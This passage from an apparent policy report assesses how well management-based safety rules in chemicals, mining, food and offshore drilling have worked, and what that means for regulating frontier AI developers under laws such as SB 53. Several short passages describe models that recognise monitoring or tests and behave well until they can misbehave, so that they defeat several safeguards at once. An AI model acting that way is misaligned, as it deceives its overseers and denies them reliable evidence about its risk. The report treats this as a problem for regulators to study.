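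| Period | Fall in chemical use | Fall in use per unit of product | Implied change in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 2005 | 35% | 40% | Up about 8% |
| 2000 to 2008 | 37% | 20% | Down about 21% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In the later period, plants used 63% as much of the chemicals as before and 80% as much per unit of product, so they must have made about 79% as much product (0.63 ÷ 0.80). Much of the apparently faster progress after 2000 came from plants making less.

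The 40% fall by 2005 is no larger than the 41% fall the state had already reported for 1999. This doesn't prove that progress stopped, because the two figures may cover different plants and treat production differently, and the 20% fall after 2000 suggests that it continued. Still, the figures fit the plants' own accounts in Massey's survey, which went to all 561 plants that filed under the law in 2006 and drew 196 replies. Those plants found planning most useful in the first two rounds, roughly the first four years, although most still occasionally found a useful option in later rounds. The plants that replied may have liked the programme more than those that didn't.

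The benefits respondents reported most often were greater attention from management, better health and safety for workers, and financial savings. This supports the law's reliance on self-interest, but it doesn't show that firms would have adopted measures that benefited only the public. The state also offered training, grants and technical advice. An earlier evaluation cited by Massey found that companies cut their chemical use by an average of 9% more after an advisory visit than before it, so some of the apparent effect of planning may come from free expert help.

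If planning becomes less useful because a factory runs out of cheap improvements to the same process, its usefulness might decline more slowly at an AI developer, whose models and tools change every few months. The developer would have new hazards to find each time it planned, provided it didn't just copy its last analysis.

From the wider research, which covers voluntary schemes as well as laws, Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can improve environmental results, but not by enough, or reliably enough, to be the mainstay of environmental protection. Part of the difficulty is that managers vary. In a study of pulp and paper mills in four countries, which Coglianese and Nash describe, Robert Kagan and colleagues found managers who went well beyond the law and others who resisted even their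 basic legal duties. A planning rule probably does most for managers between these extremes.

### Chemical accidents before and after RMP

Factories release pollution every day, but most chemical plants go for decades without a serious accident. RMP, the EPA's planning rule for chemical accidents, does require plants to file a plan at least every five years, with a history of their accidents over the previous five. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, compared the filings of 1999–2000 with those of 2004–05. They worked under an agreement with the EPA, and two EPA engineers took part, so the study is close to being the agency's own assessment.

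The comparison covers 10,446 plants that filed both times. Their first filings mostly describe the years before they had to submit a plan, and their second filings describe the years after.

| Reported by the same 10,446 plants | 1999–2000 filings | 2004–05 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with reportable consequences | 1,139 | 894 |
| Accidents that injured workers | 761 | 540 |
| Accidents with off-site consequences | 325 | 305 |
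| Deaths on site | 32 | 47 |
| Property damage on site | $891 million | $825 million |

Accidents with consequences fell by 21.5%, too large a drop to attribute to chance. Most of the drop came from accidents that injured workers. Accidents that affected people or property outside the plant, which are RMP's main target, fell by only 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

Worker injuries are also where a change in record-keeping could most easily look like an improvement in safety. A manager has some discretion over whether a minor injury is reportable, but would find it hard to leave out an accident that forced neighbours to evacuate. Kleindorfer and colleagues cite research on all American workplaces that attributes 83% of a large fall in recorded injuries to a change in OSHA's record-keeping rules. They conclude that changes in reporting may account for some or all of the drop in chemical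 accidents.

Other facts favour the rule. The plants held larger stocks of regulated chemicals in the second period, and the industry's output had grown, so even a constant number of accidents could mean that plants were handling chemicals more safely. The comparison also covers only plants that filed twice, which leaves out some that may have improved the most. The number of plants filing fell from 15,145 to 12,065, largely because owners reduced their stocks below the threshold or switched to substances that RMP doesn't cover. Some water treatment works, for example, stopped using chlorine gas and so could no longer release it.

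This improvement, if it is real, came more from RMP's threshold quantities than from its planning duties. Kleindorfer and colleagues are cautious about the drop because some plants that should have filed may not have. The data also omit accidents involving chemicals not on the RMP list.

### What the agencies had expected

The EPA had hoped for far more. OSHA had estimated that PSM, its own planning rule for chemical plants, would cut accidents by 80%. The EPA thought this optimistic and assumed 50%. It then assumed that RMP would halve the accidents that remained, for a combined reduction of 75%:

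1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75

RMP's share of this was 25 percentage points. The 21.5% fall is close to that, if all of it was real and RMP caused it. But the rule did badly on the benefits that the EPA had counted in its cost-benefit analysis. Kleindorfer and colleagues valued the changes in the table using the EPA's figures of $5.4 million for a death and $19,000 for an injury. The drop in property damage was worth about $13.3 million a year and the drop in injuries about $0.8 million, but the 15 additional deaths were valued as a loss of $16.2 million a year. The net loss was about $2 million a year, before counting the roughly $18 million a year that the rule cost plants.

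Those 15 extra deaths equal the number killed in a single accident, the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Without them, the estimated benefit would have been about $14 million a year. An evaluation that one accident can change so much is weak evidence of whether the rule works. But Kleindorfer and colleagues point out that it would be wrong to discard Texas City as a freak event, because the rule is meant to prevent such accidents.

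PSM is harder to judge because OSHA didn't require plants to report their accidents to it. OSHA projected that PSM would prevent 264 deaths a year in its sixth to tenth years, according to Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott's *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems for Managing Low-Probability Chemical Process Risks* (2006). The first RMP filings, which allow a rough check, recorded 32 deaths in five years, or about six a year. Even if these were the 20% of deaths that PSM had failed to prevent, PSM would have prevented only about 26 a year, a tenth of the projection. PSM and RMP cover somewhat different plants, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

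Trends in accidents and damage claims also provide little evidence that PSM worked. Rosenthal and colleagues cite an analysis that found no significant trend in accidents or injuries between 1995 and 1999. Coglianese and Lazer report a more favourable figure, a 40% fall in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. But PSM dates from 1992, halfway through that period, and a few huge losses can dominate such totals. The 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, alone cost more than $1 billion.

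After major accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, the European Union revised its Seveso Directive in 1996 to require safety management systems. Rosenthal and colleagues cite reviews that found that the number of major accidents stayed roughly constant.

They still believe that good management prevents accidents and suggest that many firms never adopted effective systems. This may well be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any fall in accidents can be credited to the management rule and the lack of one blamed on the firms. European officials found that management failures had contributed to more than 85% of reported major accidents. But investigators look for such failures after an accident, and an equally thorough search might find as many at plants that never had one.

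Rosenthal and colleagues propose a better test. Researchers would compare the management of 100 plants that had suffered a certain kind of accident with that of 100 similar plants that had not. If the first group more often neglected maintenance or skipped reviews of changes, regulators would know which parts of a plan deserve the most attention.

### Offshore drilling

The American Safety and Environmental Management Systems rule requires offshore oil and gas operators to run a safety management programme and have outsiders audit it. The National Academies explain that the rule's effect is difficult to isolate because many drilling contractors work in several countries, and the United Kingdom had required similar programmes for years. If a British company's American rigs are safe, the cause may be the American rule or the safety system the company already had.

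To evaluate a rule, then, one has to know what firms would have done without it. The same problem will arise with AI because the leading developers had safety frameworks before California required them. A regulator that compares a developer's 2027 framework with no framework will greatly exaggerate what the law achieved. It should compare that framework with the one the developer had before the law, and check what the developer changed in its operations.

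### The RMP rule in 2026

The EPA expanded RMP in 2024, and on 24 February 2026 it proposed to undo much of the expansion. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would, among other changes, revise the duty of some plants to study safer technologies and alternatives. The agency wants to reduce the burden on plants, remove duplicate duties and bring RMP closer to PSM, according to *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), a notice from the occupational health association AIHA. The comment period had closed by August, and the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported that a final rule was expected later in the year.

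Accident records can't show whether the 2024 additions were worth keeping. The agency proposed changing them about two years after adopting them, and even ten years of reports hadn't shown whether the original rule worked. Supporters can't use the records to prove that the additions prevented any accidents, either.

### Why rare disasters defeat evaluation

A single plant's accident record is almost useless as evidence of how safe it is. Rosenthal and colleagues calculate from the first RMP filings that the average plant has a reportable accident about once in 40 years. Such a plant has an 88% chance of going five years without one, and a plant with three times the accident rate still has a 68% chance, so five years without an accident hardly distinguishes the two.

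Pooling all the plants in a country solves this problem for ordinary accidents but not for disasters. Suppose a country averages 1.5 chemical disasters a year and a new rule prevents 30% of them, leaving 1.05. How many years of data would an evaluator need both before and after the rule to be reasonably sure that the drop was not luck?

If disasters happen independently, their number over a period varies by chance with a variance equal to the expected number. Over T years, the expected difference between the two periods is 0.45T, and its standard deviation is the square root of 2.55T. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant when it is at least 1.96 standard deviations. In general, with a yearly rate of λ₁ before the rule and λ₂ after it, this requires

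T = 1.96² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

or, in this example,

T = 3.84 × 2.55 / 0.2025 ≈ 48 years.

The evaluator therefore needs 48 years on each side, or 96 in all. With that many years, the expected difference is just large enough, but the actual difference will fall short about half the time, so the study would have an even chance of missing a rule that worked. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the evaluator would need about 99 years on each side.

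The same formula shows how much easier it is to evaluate a rule when the events it aims to prevent are common. For AI, the table again assumes that each of seven frontier developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year.

| Events counted | Average number a year | Years on each side to detect a 30% cut | Years on each side to detect a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMP accidents with consequences | 228 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
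| Chemical disasters | 1.5 | 48 | 15 |
| Catastrophes at seven AI developers | 0.07 | About 1,040 | About 330 |

These figures are optimistic. Some plants have repeated accidents, so real counts vary more than the formula assumes, which is why Kleindorfer and colleagues had to use a different statistical model. The formula also assumes that nothing except the rule changes, which is doubtful for chemical plants over a century and not credible for AI developers over even five years.

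There are too few frontier developers for evaluators to solve the problem by studying more of them. Evaluators also can't easily copy Bennear's comparison between states. Massachusetts law requires a factory there to plan, while a similar factory in another state may not have to. But a frontier developer usually offers the same model everywhere, so if California's law makes the model safer, people in Texas benefit too, and Texas can't serve as a comparison group.

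### Near misses as a substitute

Regulators could instead count near misses, events that might have caused a disaster but didn't. If frontier developers together had 20 break-ins a year like those Anthropic disclosed, detecting a 30% reduction would take less than four years on each side by the formula, which is still slow for AI but no longer hopeless.

Chemical plants already collect suitable data. Oktem, Seider and Soroush (2013) consider the alarm records of plant control systems an underused source of information about the probability of serious accidents. When a temperature or pressure leaves its normal range, safety systems act to bring it back. If they fail and the reading moves further out of range, a more urgent alarm triggers stronger measures. If those fail too, the plant starts an emergency shutdown, and if the shutdown fails, there is an accident.

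Suppose a reactor leaves its normal range 1,000 times a year. The first safety system fails once in 100 times, the second once in 50, and the emergency shutdown once in 100. The expected number of accidents is

1,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.002 a year,

or one in 500 years. The plant can learn the first two failure rates from its own alarms within a few years, long before it has an accident.

But this multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently. Suppose that one in every 10,000 times the reactor leaves its normal range, the cause is a power fault that also disables all three safety systems. That alone would cause an accident about once in ten years, 50 times the calculated risk. The alarm records probably wouldn't show this risk, because the first such fault would destroy the reactor, with no near misses beforehand.

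Common, minor events can be even less informative about disasters. In 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for 19 days. The company had a very good record on ordinary injuries. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, whom Rosenthal and colleagues quote, argued that such records reflect slips and falls, and that focusing on them can make a company complacent about explosions. Rosenthal and colleagues find the argument plausible but note that nobody had backed it with a proper analysis. British figures they reproduce show that minor and major events can at least follow different trends. Between 1999–2000 and 2003–04, major accidents at high-hazard sites fell from ten a year to one, while reported "dangerous occurrences", such as leaks and small fires, fell only from 177 to 152.

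The number of near-miss reports is also ambiguous. If a company reports twice as many near misses as last year, its plant may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have become more willing to report problems. If a regulator punishes companies for high numbers, they will soon report fewer near misses. The American offshore regulator has tried to avoid this by having a separate government statistics bureau run a confidential near-miss reporting system.

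AI developers can at least search their transcripts for near misses that nobody reported. But they also face an unusually bad version of the power fault, because a model that can recognise monitoring and behave well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave could defeat several safeguards at once. As models became better at this, developers would record fewer near misses even though the danger was growing. Planting test cases would reveal only some of this behaviour.

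Near misses are therefore more useful as evidence for inspectors than as the basis for legal limits on firms. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* similarly argues that such data may not be closely enough related to major accidents for a regulator to set binding limits on them, but that they can help it monitor the effects of its rules and help firms examine their own programmes.

### The missing evidence

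After reviewing pipeline and offshore rules in several countries, the National Academies reported in 2018 a lack of systematic research on which types of rule work and under what conditions. They found that claims about the advantages of one type or another were "too often anecdotal". Bennear's study is a rare exception, but it covers routine pollution, which is far easier to measure than disasters.

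This conclusion applies to every type of safety rule, including detailed technical standards and limits on outcomes. Nobody has shown that management-based regulation prevents catastrophes, but the calculation above would be just as discouraging for a licensing law or a compute threshold.

Legislators can at least avoid OSHA's mistake of introducing a planning rule without collecting accident reports. For AI, reporting on shared agent tests could begin a year before the planning duties, with the same definition of failure throughout, to give evaluators a baseline.

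## How firms game planning rules

When accidents continue under a planning rule, either planning does little to prevent them or firms are not really planning. Rosenthal and colleagues suspected that many chemical plants were not really planning. Their suspicion is reasonable, because the rule makes a firm pay to search for hazards, and what it finds may cost it far more than the search did. Coglianese and Lazer's two-stage model of the firm's decision helps predict where a firm will cheat.

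### Whether to look and whether to act

The firm has to pay the planning cost C before it knows the payoff M from carrying out the plan. There are three possible results:

- The firm doesn't plan, and loses P₁, the expected penalty for not planning.
- It plans but doesn't act, and loses C + P₂, where P₂ is the expected penalty for not following through.
- It plans and acts, and gets M − C.

An expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined, so it is $100,000 for a $1 million fine imposed on one offender in ten. What the law has to enforce depends on what the firm would do if both penalties were zero.

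| Scenario | Planning, seen in advance | Acting, once the plan exists | What the law must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Worth the cost | Pays | Nothing | Firms that join Europe's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| B | Not worth the cost | Pays | Planning | Massachusetts plants that use toxic chemicals |
| C | Worth the cost | Loses money | Acting | A firm that hopes to save money by cutting waste, then finds that the useful changes are expensive |
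| D | Not worth the cost | Loses money | Both | Food plants, because investigators can rarely trace an illness to one plant |

Coglianese and Lazer think D is probably the most common. B does occur. Massachusetts plants are legally free to ignore their plans, yet about 80% of those in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

In Scenario C, a penalty for not acting on a study's findings can discourage a firm from doing the study. The two authors' example is a firm with a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving and a 10% chance of finding a measure that would cost it $2 million and benefit only the public. Suppose the study costs $20,000. If the firm finds the public measure, it will adopt it only if the penalty for ignoring it is more than $2 million.

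| Expected penalty for not acting | Average gain from looking | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | Looks, and ignores the costly measure |
| $500,000 | $30,000 | Looks, ignores the costly measure and accepts the penalty |
| $3 million | −$120,000 | Doesn't look |

To make the firm both search and repair, the law must add a second expected penalty, of more than $120,000, for not searching. The regulator must also be able to tell a real search from a token one. If the inspector will accept a $5,000 study that is unlikely to find anything, the firm can buy that study and escape both penalties, which makes paper compliance attractive.

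### A developer deciding whether to run a test

The same sum applies to a frontier developer, although the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a test for a dangerous ability costs $2 million. It has a 10% chance of revealing an ordinary flaw that would be worth $50 million to fix before customers find it. It also has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would delay the release by 30 days, at $10 million of lost profit a day. In millions of dollars, the value of running the test is

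0.1 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 − 2 = −27.

If no delay were possible, the developer would gain $3 million on average from testing and would run the test. Because a delay is possible, it would run the test only if it expected a penalty above $27 million for not testing.

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is far below that and too small to deter a developer from testing. It is also too small to make a developer delay release after a bad result, because the same maximum applies to one that runs the test and ignores the result. If the developer could release the model anyway and pay $1 million, a bad result would cost it $1 million instead of $300 million, and the test would be worth $2.9 million. Under the FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day, the expected penalty for not testing could exceed $27 million after four weeks if detection were certain, or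 after eight weeks if the chance of detection were one in two.

The calculation so far leaves out the developer's own interest in avoiding a disaster. Suppose that releasing the dangerous model carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion. Catching the danger would then save the company another $100 million on average, or $10 million after allowing for the 10% chance that the danger exists. This raises the total to minus $17 million, so the developer still prefers not to look. A developer that can fix problems quickly has much less reason to avoid finding them. If the repair took five days instead of 30, the total would be plus $8 million.

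### Hidden hazards and false records

Management-based regulation relies on firms knowing more about their hazards than inspectors do. Coglianese and Lazer point out that this knowledge also lets firms conceal hazards. A firm gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find, particularly if fixing it is expensive. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a well-hidden hazard can't be counted until it causes an accident.

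An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners in April 2010, did expose such concealment. American law requires mine operators to look for hazards and record them in books that inspectors can read. Federal investigators found that the company had kept a second set of books for its own use, which described hazards missing from the official ones.

A critic of HACCP whom Coglianese and Lazer cite warned in 1997 that food companies had little reason not to falsify their records, particularly without whistleblower protection. The Peanut Corporation of America later shipped peanut products with certificates stating that they were free of Salmonella, although some batches had tested positive and others had not been tested. Investigators linked its products to an outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine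 deaths. In 2015 a federal court sentenced the company's former head to 28 years in prison. Most peanut processors did not have to follow HACCP at the time, so the case doesn't show how common fraud was under that rule, but HACCP depends on the same kind of document. In about half of the Food and Drug Administration's early inspections of seafood plants, the production line the inspector had chosen was not running, so the inspector could review only the paperwork.

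An AI developer's transcripts are harder to forge than a temperature log, but the developer can easily leave some out. Anthropic missed the transcripts of the January 2026 break-in in its own search, apparently by accident. A dishonest developer could withhold such files on purpose, and an outside reviewer would not be able to tell this from an accidental omission.

A company can also openly leave a hazard out of the document that the state can enforce. Anthropic has a voluntary safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, charged that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a large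 developer to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, but an accurate description need not commit the developer to anything. Calvin was able to read the compliance framework and object to it, which nobody could do with the mine's second set of books.

### Thin analysis

A firm can reach a convenient answer without lying, by choosing the method and experts most likely to give that answer and stopping once they do. The Massachusetts regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, and an inspector would find it hard to prove that a short, unimaginative study fell below that standard. Coglianese and Lazer expect that where a regulator can't evaluate the planning, firms will produce the plans that are cheapest to carry out.

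Anthropic's risk reports are the best available test of how thorough a leading developer's analysis is, because the company has let outsiders review them. Its February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. According to the review, the judgement about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Researchers who use a model every day know a lot about it, but these worked for the company that made it, and 16 is a small sample even if they were all candid.

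The next report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in August and examined METR's central worry, that a model might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

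Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked more closely at the danger that AI would speed up AI research. It also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

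Weak evidence doesn't prove that a company is gaming the rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods for measuring the risk. Even so, a regulator who saw only the conclusion of each report would have learned that the risk was low, but not how little evidence supported that conclusion. If the risk rose, the same methods might well produce the same reassuring answer. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so even an honest and thorough analysis can underestimate the danger.

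### The 2005 explosion at Texas City

The clearest example of a firm complying with a planning rule only on paper is BP's Texas City refinery, which was subject to process safety management (PSM). On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit overfilled a tall distillation tower. Flammable liquid overflowed into a vent system and out of its stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors, all in or near office trailers that BP had allowed close to the unit, and injured 180 other people.

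On paper, the refinery had written procedures, hazard analyses, a system for managing changes and regular audits. In its 2007 report on the accident, the US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had filled the tower above the level in the procedure in most of the earlier startups it examined. Managers neither stopped them nor corrected the procedure. BP's rules required a safety review before the startup that led to the accident, but nobody carried one out, and staff started the unit despite reports of faulty instruments. The board found a "check the box" mentality, in which staff signed off on safety requirements that they had not met.

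At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The Baker panel reported in January 2007 that BP's audits had concentrated on whether the legally required management systems existed, and did not appear to have been used to check whether those systems made the refineries safer. The panel also found the same faults recurring in successive audits, which suggested that managers were not fixing the causes. BP had taken a falling rate of ordinary injuries as a sign that its processes were safe, the same mistake that Hopkins saw at Longford.

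The Baker panel's evidence is stronger than that of an ordinary accident investigation because the panel found material weaknesses at all five refineries it examined, including the four where the explosion had not happened. Those four had avoided a disaster on this scale despite poor process safety, so their managers had little reason to think anything was wrong.

### When the head office means it

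A firm's compliance can exist only on paper even when its senior managers seem committed to safety. In *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (2009), Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair studied Australian mining companies whose senior managers seemed committed to the elaborate safety systems they had adopted. Practice at the mines varied widely. Where workers and local managers distrusted the people above them, they often completed forms and audits without changing how they worked. The study relies on interviews at a limited number of sites, so it can't show how common this is, but it suggests that an inspector who talks only to the head office may get the wrong impression.

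In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel looked for the same gap in a much larger group, American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had promised to police their own compliance. They were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

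Coglianese and Crum compare management-based regulation to a leash, which protects passers-by only while somebody holds the handle. Even a developer that intends to maintain its safeguards can let them lapse without noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that guarded against chemical and biological misuse, and revised an earlier risk rating as a result. During that time, Anthropic's plan described a protection that was not fully in place. The gap looks like an oversight, and the company reported it, but nobody could have discovered it by reading the plan.

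### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The usual response to paper compliance is an audit. An auditor chosen and paid by the firm may want to please it, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that a regulator then has to judge the auditor as well as the firm. A private auditor paid by the Peanut Corporation had rated the company's main plant "superior" in 2008.

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how serious the problem can be. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm, and the plants had always selected and paid the auditors themselves. In the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes at once:

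1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust and soot. Independent measurements showed that 59% did, so roughly 52 of every 100 plants broke the limit while auditors reported them as compliant. Suspiciously many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

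Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the system mattered more than the auditors' character. The better audits also led plants to cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

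The experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement. Also, the auditors were measuring dust in chimneys, and those measurements have a right answer.

### How independent is METR?

Unlike the Gujarati auditors, METR had no fee to lose when it reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, because its agreement was unpaid (METR, 2026). But Anthropic decided which reviewers to invite, how much they could see and, to varying degrees, what they could publish.

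| METR's work on Anthropic, 2026 | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Anthropic's answers and benchmark scores; ten working days with the model | Review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic made no redactions |
| Speed of AI research, 5 November | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

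In its November work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate and arguably also about safety, but the redactions leave the public to rely on METR's word instead of the evidence. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the full version without helping a competitor.

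METR's access had already begun to widen by then. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

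A month earlier, Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that no such arrangement could work. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The objection about authority is the most serious. More access doesn't answer it, because a company that can end an arrangement at will can do so when the findings become damaging.

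METR's record is better than Gyges's argument would predict. It has repeatedly published criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, while Gujarat's auditors rarely reported anything unwelcome. But researchers could prove that the Gujarat auditors were wrong because somebody repeated the measurements, and nobody has yet checked METR's work in this way.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

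A firm can also avoid breaking its plan by rewriting it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

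Anthropic publicly explained why it narrowed its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks it had hoped for. Firstpost reports that it cited heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

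Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports, external review of those reports and a roadmap for safety work. The company weakened its most demanding promise but made its reasoning easier for outsiders to examine. Many outside observers still considered the change a broken commitment, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

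The two-stage model would have predicted the change. A pause would have cost Anthropic a great deal, so M was heavily negative, and the policy was voluntary, so there was no legal penalty P₂ to offset it. Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone else stop. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was valuable because it would bind the company when keeping it became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached.

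The company published the change and explained it, so this wasn't paper compliance. But it shows that if a law enforces only a firm's own plan, the firm can loosen its own obligations. SB 53 would let a developer loosen its legally binding framework in the same way.

### Choosing and paying auditors

The Gujarat reforms would be fairly easy to copy for frontier AI. Developers could pay a levy into a government fund, and the government could randomly assign each developer a licensed auditor. Even with only three licensed firms, an auditor would no longer win business by being lenient. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the largest developers hire their own verifiers, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, although a verifier that approved a bad model could lose its licence.

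Repeating a sample of audits is also less likely to expose a dishonest auditor when there are few audits. If a regulator repeats one audit in five, an auditor who falsifies five reports has a 67% chance of exposure, but an auditor who falsifies only one has a 20% chance. The FRONTIER Act's top tier would have roughly five companies, each with two verifier reports a year, so the government could recheck all of the roughly ten reports if it had the staff.

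Deciding what to recheck is harder. Cotra objects that AI companies don't make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove, and thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature. A second team could repeat a test of how often an agent leaves its assigned task, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated a dust reading, but it couldn't recheck the judgement that catastrophic risk is "low" in the same way. Auditors might therefore start by checking the measurements in a developer's report and stating which of its conclusions those measurements don't support.

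### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

Employees can expose misconduct that auditors miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main securities regulator. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that paying whistleblowers matters as well as protecting them.

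SB 53 protects safety staff from retaliation but doesn't reward them for reporting. Adding a reward would achieve little while fines stay so low. Even a reward of 30% of the maximum $1 million fine would be only $300,000, which many senior researchers at frontier developers earn in less than a year. An employee who owns company shares could lose far more if the report harmed the company.

Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate concealment, such as a false certificate or a second set of books. They help less when everyone has stopped noticing the problem. At Texas City, overfilling the tower had become the normal way to start the unit, so an operator might not have thought it worth reporting.

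### Making a plan harder to weaken

Requiring notice before a firm loosens its plan would make it harder to do so quietly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how such a rule might work for a plan that changes often. The company's policy page lists four versions, 3.0 to 3.3, as taking effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice from 24 February, a regulator would have had until late April to consider version 3.0's removal of the pause. By then version 3.1 would have arrived, and version 3.2 would have been four days away.

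The regulator would also have to decide which changes loosen a plan. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records updates to two thresholds, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. A new definition can make a threshold clearer, stricter or easier to stay under, and some changes do more than one of these. Version 3.0 would have been especially hard to classify, because it combined a weaker promise with new procedures for outside review. A sensible rule would apply the notice period to each provision separately, so that a developer could adopt the review procedures at once but would have to wait before weakening the promise.

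The main drawback of a rule that makes commitments easy to add but hard to remove is that developers would make fewer of them, because their lawyers will advise against adding any. That is a good reason to combine the rule with minimum requirements that developers don't write themselves.

### Treatment of problems that firms report

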